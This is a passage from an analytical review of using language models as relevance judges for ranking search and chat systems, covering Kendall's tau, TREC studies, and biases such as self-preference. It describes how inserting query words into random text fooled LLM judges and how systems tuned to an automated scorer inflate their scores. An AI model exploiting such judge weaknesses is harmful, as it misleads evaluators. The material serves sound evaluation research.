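This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with passages in place of raters.

This result assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to the system. Suppose the scorer gives each system's passages a fixed bonus or penalty that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 0.1 across systems, and that its other errors have a variance of 0.8. The item-level r is still 0.10. But averaging over a system's passages doesn't reduce the fixed bonus or penalty, so the system-level r can't exceed √(0.1/0.2), or 0.71.

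| r between averages over | 1 item | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the system | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The same errors, but systems a third as far apart in quality | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Scorer favours some systems | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

An item-level correlation can't predict the system-level one. Even when the item-level correlation is high, people and the scorer may mostly agree about which queries are easy, which doesn't show whether they would rank the systems the same way.

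Published results vary as widely as the formula suggests. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of common mistakes in evaluating with language models, cites a study of conversational systems in which Spearman's ρ between system rankings was 1, while agreement on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. It recommends always checking the labels directly, so that the scorer doesn't hold back future systems. That check is unnecessary for ranking the current systems if the scorer has ranked them correctly. It becomes useful when the systems change, because a ranking of old systems can't show how the scorer will rate the results of new ones.

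### Kendall's τ as a share of swapped pairs

Search researchers usually compare rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so

share of pairs in opposite order = (1 − τ)/2

A τ of 0.9 means that the two rankings put 5% of the pairs in opposite order. A τ of 0.8 means 10%, and a τ of 0.5 means 25%. Two unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0 and disagree on about half the pairs.

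Kendall's τ is usually lower than r on the same data. For normally distributed scores, τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r), so the r of 0.92 in the example corresponds to a τ of about 0.74, with 13% of pairs ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 requires an r of almost 0.99. Readers who compare one paper's r with another paper's τ can easily misjudge which scorer is better.

### Where the threshold of 0.9 comes from

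The usual standard for a good τ comes from studies of human disagreement. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, first published in 1998, Voorhees tested whether TREC's system rankings depend on who judges the documents. For one year's collection, additional NIST assessors judged the same documents, and for another she used judgments from the University of Waterloo. In the first collection, two assessors agreed on less than half of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Yet the average τ between the resulting system rankings was 0.938, so only about 3% of the system pairs were swapped.

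Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had found the same pattern in 1968. They suggested that it occurs because the evaluation averages over many queries and because people disagree mainly about borderline documents. Both reasons fit the model above, in which errors unrelated to the system average out.

We can hardly expect a program's rankings to agree with those of careful assessors more closely than the assessors' rankings agree with each other. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention that grew out of Voorhees's work, under which two rankings are functionally equivalent if their τ is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8.

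The threshold is only a rough guide, because the τ between rankings based on different people's judgments also depends on the task, the number of queries and the systems. TREC's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average τ of 0.963 between rankings based on different single judges in an early TREC evaluation of question answering. In that evaluation, an automated ranking with a τ of 0.9 would have almost three times as many swapped pairs of systems as one based on a second human judge.

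Voorhees's result made Ian Soboroff of NIST wonder how bad judgments could get before the ranking changed. In 2001, he and two colleagues replaced TREC's judgments with random ones. They randomly selected documents to count as relevant from the pool that assessors would normally judge, which consists of the top results from all participating systems. The resulting ranking of systems was a fairly good approximation of the official one, but the best systems looked like the worst, as Soboroff recalls in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024).

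Javed Aslam and Robert Savell explained this result in 2003. At one TREC, an average of 11 systems found each relevant document, but only three found each irrelevant one. Systems therefore score higher under random judgments when they return the same documents as other systems. Poor systems return unusual documents, so they score below average systems. The best systems also return documents that others miss, which makes their scores too low.

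A positive τ is thus weak evidence that a scorer recognises relevance. A scorer that merely prefers popular results can also get much of the ranking right, with its errors showing up at the top.

### The dispute over TREC's assessors

The dispute began with the GPT-3.5 experiment by Faggioli and colleagues in early 2023. They used the model's grades to rank the systems from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track. The τ between this ranking and the one from human grades was 0.86, meaning the two rankings ordered 7% of system pairs differently. They measured search quality with nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the grades of the top ten results for a query, giving lower positions less weight, and divides the total by that of the best possible ranking.

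Faggioli and colleagues still opposed abandoning human judgment, partly because the model could have unknown biases and would often be evaluating systems built on similar models. Their main concern was that "LLMs are not people", whereas search engines exist to serve people. They described a range of compromises, such as having a model summarise documents for the assessors or suggest a grade that the assessor accepts or rejects.

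*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and under better conditions, using 77 runs from 19 teams at the TREC 2024 RAG track. The queries came from Bing's logs shortly before the July 2024 submission period, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen human judgments for them in training. For 27 queries, NIST's assessors judged passages entirely by hand, and the UMBRELA toolkit graded the same passages with GPT-4o.

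The results show the effect of averaging over queries. Recall@100 in the table is the share of known relevant passages that appear in a system's top 100 results.

| τ between human and automated rankings | 1 query | 9 queries | 18 queries | 27 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Recall@100 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

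The values for one query are averages over the 27 queries, and those for 9 and 18 queries are averages over random selections of queries. With nDCG@20, the rankings disagree on more than a fifth of system pairs for a single query and on 5.5% over all 27 queries.

From these results, Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automated judgments can replace manual ones for common measures of search quality, at the level of whole runs and in TREC-style evaluations. They knew that the grades differed. UMBRELA labeled an average of 108 passages per query irrelevant, compared with 172 for the assessors. This leniency doesn't affect a ranking if it benefits all systems equally.

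They also tested two compromises like those Faggioli's team had proposed. On 29 other queries, the assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected. On another 30, the assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Neither method produced system rankings noticeably closer to the fully manual one, so the team saw no clear benefit from the extra human work. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the rankings came from different queries and may have differed for that reason alone.

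Clarke and Dietz confirmed the high overall τ but argued that it came partly from systems that were easy to tell apart. Researchers who reuse a test collection usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so Clarke and Dietz computed τ again for only the systems that scored highest under the human judgments.

| Systems at TREC 2024 | τ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
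| All | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The best system by automated judgment was fifth by human judgment, and the best by human judgment was sixth by automated judgment. For a researcher who wants to know whether a new system is better than the current best, a method that gets about a quarter of such comparisons wrong is a poor substitute for human assessors.

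Still, the drop from 0.89 to 0.51 doesn't show that GPT-4o judges good systems worse than poor ones. In the first table of this section, moving the systems closer together lowers r from 0.92 to 0.53 even though the scorer makes the same errors. Two human assessors would also disagree more about the top 20 systems than about all of them. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that no second group of assessors judged the 2024 queries, so we don't know how much more they would disagree. Clarke and Dietz note that some of the differences could be statistical noise, since only 27 queries were judged by hand and there are no error bars. They think this uncertainty counts against replacing human assessors, because those who propose it have to supply the evidence.

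The critics also had a more fundamental objection, which no value of τ could resolve. Soboroff points out that relevance judges and search engines both predict which documents are relevant. Whatever provides the answer key scores perfectly by definition. If a language model writes the key, a search engine that is better than the model will lose points wherever the two disagree. The same is true of human judgments, but researchers accept human performance as the goal.

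Clarke and Dietz add that developers can put the scoring model into their own systems, and τ fell considerably when they simulated this. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that validation against a fixed set of human judgments loses its meaning as systems adapt to what these models score highly, so people have to take part in every new round of evaluation.

The results of Upadhyay and colleagues therefore support using automated judgments to compare many varied systems whose developers have not tuned them to the judge, but not to compare the future systems that critics of such judgments worry about.

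### The gap between systems at TREC 2025

The 2025 track provides a new test, with longer queries and newer models. Upadhyay and colleagues' overview of the track gives human and automated scores for 46 runs on the same 22 queries. A combination of models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the automated grades.

For nDCG@30, τ calculated from these scores is about 0.92 for all 46 runs and 0.81 for the top 20 by human judgment. The human and automated rankings of the top 20 agree much better than in 2024. For the top 10, however, τ is again only 0.51, with 11 of the 45 pairs in opposite order.

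In ten of those 11 pairs, both systems are ones that human raters ranked fourth to ninth, with human scores between 0.644 and 0.657. With 22 queries, the human ranking of these six is probably largely due to chance. Both methods put the same two systems first and second.

The published scores also show how the risk of a wrong order depends on the gap between two systems' automated scores.

| Gap in automated nDCG@30 | Pairs of systems | Pairs in opposite order |
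|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.01 | about 50 | 27 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | about 140 | 14 |
| More than 0.04 | about 840 | 0 |

When two systems were less than 0.01 apart, the automated ranking agreed with the human ranking about half the time, as expected by chance. Above 0.04, it agreed every time. The overall τ of 0.92 averages over these cases and is high because four fifths of the pairs are far apart. A researcher who knows the gap between two systems can estimate the chance of a wrong ranking much more accurately than by using the average error rate of 4%.

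The value of 0.04 applies only to this collection, and even there it isn't reliable for every system. In 2024, one run had an automated score of 0.81 but a human score of only 0.63. Its team was one of several that had used a language model's relevance judgments to order their results.

The 2025 track also evaluated answers written by the systems. The organisers listed the essential pieces of information and checked how many of them each answer fully supported. Upadhyay and colleagues compared three degrees of automation with a procedure in which people edited the list and checked the answers. Agreement with this procedure was weakest when models did everything, including judging which documents were relevant. It improved when people judged the documents, and was best when models only did the final check of each answer. Errors in the early steps evidently affect the ranking, so a high τ for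 one automated step is no evidence for automating the steps before it.

### Close comparisons of chatbots

Developers of language models often compare close versions, such as the same base model with two kinds of training. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular automated evaluations can make such comparisons. They used Chatbot Arena's May 2024 ranking, which is based on users' votes, as the human reference.

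In AlpacaEval, one of the evaluations, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences report only this automated evaluation, and they typically claim improvements of about two points. The researchers therefore recalculated τ using only pairs of models whose AlpacaEval scores differed by less than two points. They did the same for other evaluations.

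| Evaluation | τ for all pairs | τ for pairs less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 |

For AlpacaEval with the length correction, the share of model pairs that people rank in the opposite order rises from about 7% to 40% when the models are less than two points apart. Without other information, a lead that small means there is only about a 60% chance that people would rank the two models the same way.

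Xu and colleagues conclude that such small improvements aren't meaningful. That is right for a single result, but the judge's errors are only part of the reason. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts can have a standard error of almost two percentage points, so even a perfect judge would often put two close models in the wrong order. Chatbot Arena's ranking of close models is uncertain too. More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but not the error from a judge that consistently scores the worse model higher.

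Rankings also depend on the evaluation's design. Xu and colleagues ranked models by human votes, counting only comparisons with one fixed opponent. The correlation with the full Chatbot Arena ranking was below 0.6 for every opponent they tried. A very strong opponent beats two weaker models almost every time, which makes them hard to tell apart. Opponents similar in ability to the models being ranked generally worked better. The low correlations are partly due to each ranking using fewer votes, but they show that human judgments alone don't guarantee a correct ranking.

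### The measure of search quality

The same labels can also produce different rankings, depending on the measure used to score each system. Fernandes and colleagues studied this with a collection of 14,469 legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded the results for 46 queries as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant, and their rounded average was the human reference. Three language models, each with two prompts, graded the same results. The researchers then ranked 15 search systems by four measures, including precision@10, which is the share of relevant documents among the top ten, and MRR (mean reciprocal rank), which depends only on the position of the first relevant document.

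| Measure | τ, six automated scorers | τ, four single auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Recall@10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.92 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

Most of the automated rankings are equivalent to the human one by the 0.9 convention for nDCG@10 and MRR, but none is for precision or recall. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend using language models only for nDCG@10 and MRR. They suspect that the models' leniency causes the difference, because precision and recall treat every document as either relevant or not and ignore its position in the top ten. Each query has only about 6.5 relevant documents, so a few wrong labels can change the result.

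The differences between measures are smaller than this recommendation suggests. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so without ties, a τ of 0.92 means about four swapped pairs and a τ of 0.85 means about eight. When the researchers redrew the 46 queries at random, most of the confidence intervals for the automated scorers included values below 0.9. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of one method, which made some pairs especially hard to order. The study is good evidence that researchers should validate with the measure they intend to use, but it doesn't establish that precision is always unsafe.

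The comparison with single auditors is also less clear than it looks. Two of them produced rankings far from the reference under some measures, and several automated scorers came closer. But these two auditors had each left about 90 of the 812 query–document pairs ungraded, which especially affects recall. On the other hand, each auditor's grades were part of the reference, which raised the auditors' τ.

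The least biased scorer, DeepSeek-V3.2 with the simple prompt, ranked systems less accurately than a more lenient one. Its grades averaged only 0.08 points above the human average on the scale from 0 to 2, and its τ for nDCG@10 was 0.81. The Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4, when asked to give reasons first, averaged 0.52 points above the human average, but its τ was 0.92. One would expect this if its leniency benefited all systems about equally.

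### Rankings from different judges

People who have no human ratings often check a result by repeating it with another company's model. Han and Kim (2026) tested this practice in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis. Five judges compared pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems, and each contest also had one user's vote.

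The researchers expected weak agreement on single verdicts (a median κ below 0.6) and strong agreement on the rankings of the nine systems (a median τ above 0.8). The median κ was below 0.6 as expected, at 0.22, but the median τ was only 0.67.

| Judge | κ with users' votes | τ with users' ranking | Pairs of systems in opposite order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
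| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The κ values are low partly because the reference is a single user's vote, which is very noisy. The ranking averages hundreds of votes per system, so it is a better standard. But τ is imprecise with only nine systems. Han and Kim found that every judge's τ was compatible with random errors, so the rankings alone can't show whether a judge favours some systems.

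Another part of the study suggests that some judges' errors depend on which system they are judging. If the errors were unrelated to the systems, more verdicts would bring a judge's result closer to the users'. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of systems between which users had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the users' favourite in 22 of the pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to do so in 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with 100 verdicts per pair. For some of these pairs, the judge preferred the system that users liked less, and more verdicts would only confirm that preference. Some of the judges also favoured their own company's systems.

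Requiring two judges to agree helped only in some cases. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the winner in all 23 pairs and were right in 22, so requiring agreement did no better than using either judge alone. Luna reached a statistically significant result in only 14 pairs, and half of these results were wrong. When Luna and Haiku had to reach the same significant result, seven of eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. Someone without human votes would see two judges agreeing in both cases and couldn't tell whether the second judge had added anything.

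*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found more stable results. It examines a benchmark for long answers to scientific questions and repeats its comparison with human preferences using six judge models. Overall agreement and correlation barely changed from judge to judge, but agreement on the separate criterion of answer relevance was about 10 to 20 points higher with the GPT models than with the others. Changing the judge can therefore matter for one part of a score even when it makes little difference overall. Neither study justifies assuming that a result for one judge also holds for another.

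### Which comparisons a system-level coefficient supports

A high system-level τ supports using the scorer to sort a varied group of systems into better and worse ones, if they resemble the systems in the validation. For example, a company with 40 versions of its search engine could use automated scores to discard the worst 30, then have people compare the rest.

A correlation with human raters does not show that one system is better than another with nearly the same score. A validation study should therefore report how often automated and human scores rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, separately for small and large score gaps, as in the table for TREC 2025. If the automated scores of two systems differ by less than the gap at which these reversals become rare, people should judge the results, or the researcher should call the comparison undecided. More queries can narrow the range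 of undecided cases, but only if the scorer's errors do not depend on which system it is scoring.

The study should also use the same judge, prompt, measure of quality and approximate number of queries as the later comparisons. The confidence interval for τ should be computed by resampling the queries, because a typical collection has only a few dozen, which is a major source of uncertainty. If a second group of assessors grades at least some of the queries, the τ between the two groups' rankings is a fairer standard than 0.9, especially among the best systems.

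Choosing between two scorers is harder, because a ranking of nine or 15 systems contains little information. With 15 systems, a scorer that orders just three more pairs as the human raters do raises its τ by more than 0.05. Gao, Hu and Lin (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 ways of computing correlations for 32 scorers on six datasets. Pearson's r, calculated over all items pooled together, was the best at distinguishing between scorers. But a scorer may come out ahead on this measure because it agrees with human raters about which inputs are difficult, or it may favour certain systems. It is sensible to narrow the field using item-level results, then check that the remaining scorers put clearly different systems in the right order.

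Even a τ of 1 among older systems is weak evidence that automated scores will rank a new kind of system correctly. TREC's 2024 automated ranking had a τ of 0.89 with the human ranking, but its fifth-placed run was 28th in the human assessors' ranking.

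## When the scorer's errors favour some of the systems compared

Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and people give system A an average of 2.0 and system B an average of 2.1. An automated scorer reproduces every human score exactly, except that it adds 0.3 to each of A's scores. If half the items come from each system, the item-level correlation (r) between the automated and human scores is about 0.99, which would look excellent in a validation study. But the scorer's averages are 2.3 for A and 2.1 for B, so A ranks above B even though people rated B higher.

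The correlation barely changes because the error enters it squared. A bonus of b for half of the items adds about b²/4 to the variance of the automated scores. If the two systems are nearly equal in quality, this gives

r ≈ 1 / √(1 + b²/4)

For a bonus of b = 0.3, r is 0.989. Even an r of 0.95 is compatible with a bonus of 0.66, more than six times the real difference between A and B. If A is one of 20 systems in the validation, a bonus of 0.3 lowers r only to 0.998.

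Averaging over many items removes random errors but not an error that favours one system. With n independent items per system, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). The table shows, for each set of scores, how often the system it favours would have the higher average.

| Items per system | Human scores put B first | Automated scores put A first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 76% |
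| 100 | 76% | 92% |
| 400 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1,600 | 99.8% | almost 100% |

More items make people more certain of the right answer and the scorer more certain of the wrong one. In general, as the number of items grows, the automated difference between A and B approaches

(human average of A − human average of B) + (bias for A − bias for B)

where each bias is the mean signed difference for that system. If the biases differ by more than the real gap, and in the opposite direction, the scorer reverses the order. A significance test gives no warning, because it allows only for chance in the choice of items. With 400 items per system, the scorer's lead for A would typically be statistically significant, while the human lead for B would not.

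### Model-based search systems under LLM judges

Many search engines now use a language model as a *re-ranker*, which reorders the results of a simpler first search. An LLM judge that makes the same mistakes as the re-ranker will score the re-ranker's results too high. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this on queries from two TREC tracks. For each query, all the systems reordered the same 100 passages, retrieved by BM25, a long-established formula based on the query words in a passage.

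The researchers compared seven model-based re-rankers with six "oracles". The perfect oracle sorts the passages by their human grades, and the other five are copies of it with deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the top passage with the bottom one. Versions of Google's Gemini served as judges. The table gives some of the nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 queries.

| System | Human assessors | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Difference |
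|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
| Oracle with top and bottom passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |
| Re-ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| RankT5, a re-ranker trained for the task | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro placed all seven re-rankers above all six oracles. According to the published scores, it reversed the human order in 37 of the 42 comparisons between a re-ranker and an oracle, but in only 5 of the other 49 comparisons. It therefore ordered systems of the same type quite well, but its errors between types reduced τ over all 14 systems to only 0.08.

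*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* interprets this as a clear and substantial bias towards model-based rankers. The table is strong evidence that the judge's errors depend on the system, but weaker evidence that the judge favours model-based rankers. The oracles use the same human grades that then score them, so they benefit from every quirk of the assessor. A second human assessor would also have lowered their scores, by an unknown amount. BM25 isn't a language model, yet it gained as much as the re-rankers, although they had less room to gain because nDCG cannot exceed 1.

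A comparison without oracles is more convincing. Two of the re-rankers used the same method with different models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and FLAN-UL2. On the 2020 queries, the Gemini re-ranker scored 0.699 and the FLAN-UL2 re-ranker 0.718 under the human assessors' grades, but the three larger Gemini judges all put the Gemini re-ranker first. The difference was statistically significant in both years under Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades, and in neither year under the human grades. This is consistent with the judges favouring their own model family, although the Gemini re-ranker may also have been better by a margin too small to detect with human grades for a few dozen queries.

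The researchers also tested whether the judge gives higher grades to text just because it is machine-written. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in a sample of 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly lower grades, if anything. So the judge probably favours model-based rankers because of the passages they choose, not because of a machine-like style.

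*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference more directly by turning eight re-rankers from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1) into judges. Some re-rankers answer "true" or "false" when asked whether a passage is relevant, and that answer served as the label. For others, a passage counted as relevant if its score exceeded a threshold.

Several of these judges would pass an ordinary validation. RankLLaMA-7B's ranking of the 37 runs in TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, for example, had a τ of 0.89 with the human ranking. But when the judges evaluated BM25 and all eight re-rankers, each tended to give its highest scores to itself, followed by other members of its family. RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while RankLLaMA-13B reversed the two, so at least one of them must have ordered the pair incorrectly.

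The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's families second. They rated the Rank1 family, whose models write out their reasoning before answering, much lower and in some cases close to BM25 alone. The human scores may be unfair to Rank1 too. On the 2019 queries, assessors had graded 96% of RankLLaMA-7B's top ten results but only 85% of Rank1-7B's, and TREC's usual scoring treats ungraded results as irrelevant. So human grades collected for older systems can also favour those systems.

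### Query words and bias in the other direction

Other errors favour older search methods, which rank passages by the query words they contain. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on passages that NIST assessors had graded. The best models agreed with the assessors about as well as human judges usually agree with each other. But the passages they wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the query's words than the passages they correctly rejected. For GPT-4, the averages were 80% and 69%.

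To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers inserted the query at a random position in passages of 100 random English words. With the shortest of three prompts, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o, the newest model tested, made this mistake much less often. These rates probably don't hold for current models, but the test shows that agreement with assessors can hide a specific weakness. Across 27 combinations of model and prompt, κ with the assessors accounted for a little less than half of the variation in how susceptible the model was to inserted query words.

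A scorer with this weakness will favour search engines that match words over those that match meaning. In *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used the same nine models to rank the systems submitted to the 2021 and 2022 tracks. The automated rankings correlated highly with the human ones, but the models may have boosted traditional systems more than neural ones, which would fit this bias. Among the judges that Meng and colleagues tested, monoT5 and RankLLaMA overrated BM25, while Rank1 and the GPT-4o-based UMBRELA scored it about right.

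The direction of the bias therefore depends on the judge and the systems, and some combinations may have no bias. Alaofi and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2023 track in which neither T5 nor GPT-4, used as a judge, favoured systems that contained the same model. No general correction, such as deducting a fixed amount from the score of every model-based system, would work.

Alaofi and colleagues also examined how well the automated labels separate systems. The scores differed less from system to system than under human labels, and some meaningful improvements were not statistically significant. But a capable model and the human judges never reached opposite conclusions that were both significant. A clear human preference is therefore unlikely to turn into a clear automated preference for the other system. This doesn't rule out the opening example, in which 400 items per system would typically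 give a significant automated lead for A but no significant human lead for B.

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) reports an extremely high rate of false positives, which are significant differences under automated labels that human labels do not confirm, and finds that automated labels rank the best systems unfairly. The false-positive result is compatible with the absence of significant contradictions, since a false positive only requires the human result to be inconclusive. It is harder to reconcile with automated labels separating systems less well than human labels do. The choice of models and collections may explain the difference. A single judge can also make both kinds of error. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a difference between two re-rankers that the human grades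 did not support, and missed another difference that was highly significant by human grades.

### Whether models and people mark the same text

A model can give the same label as a person for a different reason, in which case the two may not agree on other kinds of documents. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, studied this with two collections of Wikipedia articles from 2009 and 2010. Human assessors had highlighted all the text relevant to a query in each article. The researchers gave models six examples and asked them to extract the relevant text from over 10,000 articles the assessors had judged relevant.

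On average, the assessors had highlighted between 53% and 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini marked, depending on the examples and the collection. The model found between 67% and 84% of what they had highlighted. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B often marked far too much. In the 2009 collection, it marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several separate places or was a short passage in a long article. Saha and colleagues had little information on how well two assessors would agree on the same task, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch is due to model error.

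If a model overlooks short relevant passages when it grades whole documents, it will put some search engines at a disadvantage. An engine that finds the one useful paragraph in a long article would score lower than an engine that returns short articles devoted to the topic.

In a separate test, the models only had to decide whether an article was relevant. Llama accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles, but it also accepted about 70% of the irrelevant ones near the top of a list merged from many search systems, compared with a little over half of those ranked 700 to 800. It was therefore more likely to wrongly accept the irrelevant articles that search engines rank highly, and the engines would get credit for returning them. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem and rejected between 28% and 43% of the relevant articles.

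Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between query words and Llama's false alarms. Among irrelevant articles, the model's estimated probability of relevance correlated with the BM25 score at ρ = 0.26 to 0.28. They think this contradicts the earlier finding about query words. However, they used only articles from the top 100 of the merged list. These probably all contain many query words, and such a narrow range lowers ρ. Their result also concerns words that occur naturally in an article, not a query inserted into random text.

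### A scorer can also be a search engine

Soboroff argues that relevance judges and search engines do the same job. If so, anyone can turn a scorer into a re-ranker by having it grade the top results and sorting them by grade. Meng and colleagues did the reverse, using re-rankers as judges, and their results support the argument. Although the re-rankers were not designed for judging, they matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of the comparisons with human labels.

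Suppose people consider passages 1 to 5 relevant, while the scorer accepts passages 1 to 4 and passage 6. The scorer would give four out of five to a system that returns passages 1 to 5, and five out of five to a system that repeats the scorer's mistake by returning passage 6 instead of passage 5.

A scorer can't correctly measure how much better a system is than the scorer itself, which matters most when comparing the best systems. It can still rank two mediocre search engines correctly if both are far worse than the scorer and don't make the same mistakes. Soboroff makes an exception for scorers that have more information about relevance than the systems they evaluate, for example because their developers trained them on human judgments for the same queries. The exception applies only while the systems lack that information.

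### What happens when systems adopt the scorer

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every developer used the scorer in this way. They took the systems submitted to TREC's 2024 RAG track, reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, and kept the original order among passages with equal grades. They then scored the reordered results once with the same UMBRELA grades and once with human grades.

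For the top 60 systems, τ fell from 0.85 to 0.63, so the share of system pairs that the automated and human scores ranked in opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top ten, τ was 0.38, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems had automated nDCG scores above 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, but their human scores were between 0.68 and 0.72.

The negative τ is weak evidence by itself, because five systems make only ten pairs, and two unrelated rankings would have a τ of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. Part of the overall fall also comes from reordering everyone's results by the same grades. This makes the systems more alike, so even two human assessors would have more trouble agreeing on their order. But this similarity can't explain why the automated scores were at least 0.23 higher than the human ones.

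Developers can produce this effect in good faith. In the simulation, reordering by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the systems by human standards too, so a conscientious developer would want to do it. One run that Clarke's team actually submitted applied a similar method to the organisers' baseline, moving it from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking and from seventh to third in the automated one. Another of the team's runs was built to score well automatically, and did much better with the automated judge than with people. The improvement from reordering is real, but the automated scores overstate it and can no longer be used to measure it.

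A little algebra shows why the original correlation does not reveal the problem. If both sets of scores are converted to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the relation between them is a straight line, passages with an automated score of z have an average human score of r × z, where r is the correlation. With r = 0.8, passages with an automated score of 2 have an average human score of only 1.6, so the scorer overrates them by an average of 0.4 standard deviations. A system that selects passages by their automated scores benefits from this error across its whole selection, while a system that selects them in some other way does not.

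The selection also lowers the correlation among the remaining passages. If the spread of the automated scores falls to 0.3 of its original value, the earlier formula for r′ gives a fall in r from 0.8 to about 0.37. The correlation falls even though the scorer hasn't changed, because it is now grading passages that were, in effect, selected using its own scores.

A coefficient measured before systems adopted the scorer describes passages that other methods selected, so even a correct one can be useless a year later. Clarke and Dietz predict that the correlation between automated and human rankings will weaken further as developers build such scorers into their systems in more refined ways. Training a search engine on the scorer's labels could have the same effect as using the scorer to reorder results, since the engine learns to find passages the scorer rates as relevant.

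### Why a second model is a weak check

A researcher who suspects a bias may have another company's model grade the same items. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Maik Fröbe and co-workers that found, according to its title, that language models agree with one another more than with human assessors. Meng and colleagues report that the study also shows that LLM judges favour search systems based on language models.

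Closer agreement among models doesn't in itself prove that they share a bias. Models may simply be more consistent than people, and two precise measures of the same thing will correlate better with each other than with a noisy one. The two explanations make different predictions if at least two people have rated the items. If models and people measure the same thing and all their errors are independent, the attenuation formula gives

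r between model and person = √(r between models × r between people)

Suppose two models' scores correlate at 0.88 and two people's scores at 0.67. A model's scores should then correlate with a person's at about 0.77. If the actual correlation is 0.65, the scores from at least one pair share something that the other pair's scores don't reflect.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recommends using several models as judges, since this can reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own family. Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model but leaves the ones they share. A panel of monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges would partly cancel each model's preference for itself, but both models marked down the Rank1 family, so the panel would too.

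### Checks for each system

The most useful check is to calculate the scorer's mean signed error separately for each system, which requires people to rate only a random sample of each system's results. If the scorer is 0.4 points too high for one system and 0.1 too high for another, it gives the first an advantage of 0.3 points, so an automated lead for the first system smaller than 0.3 isn't meaningful.

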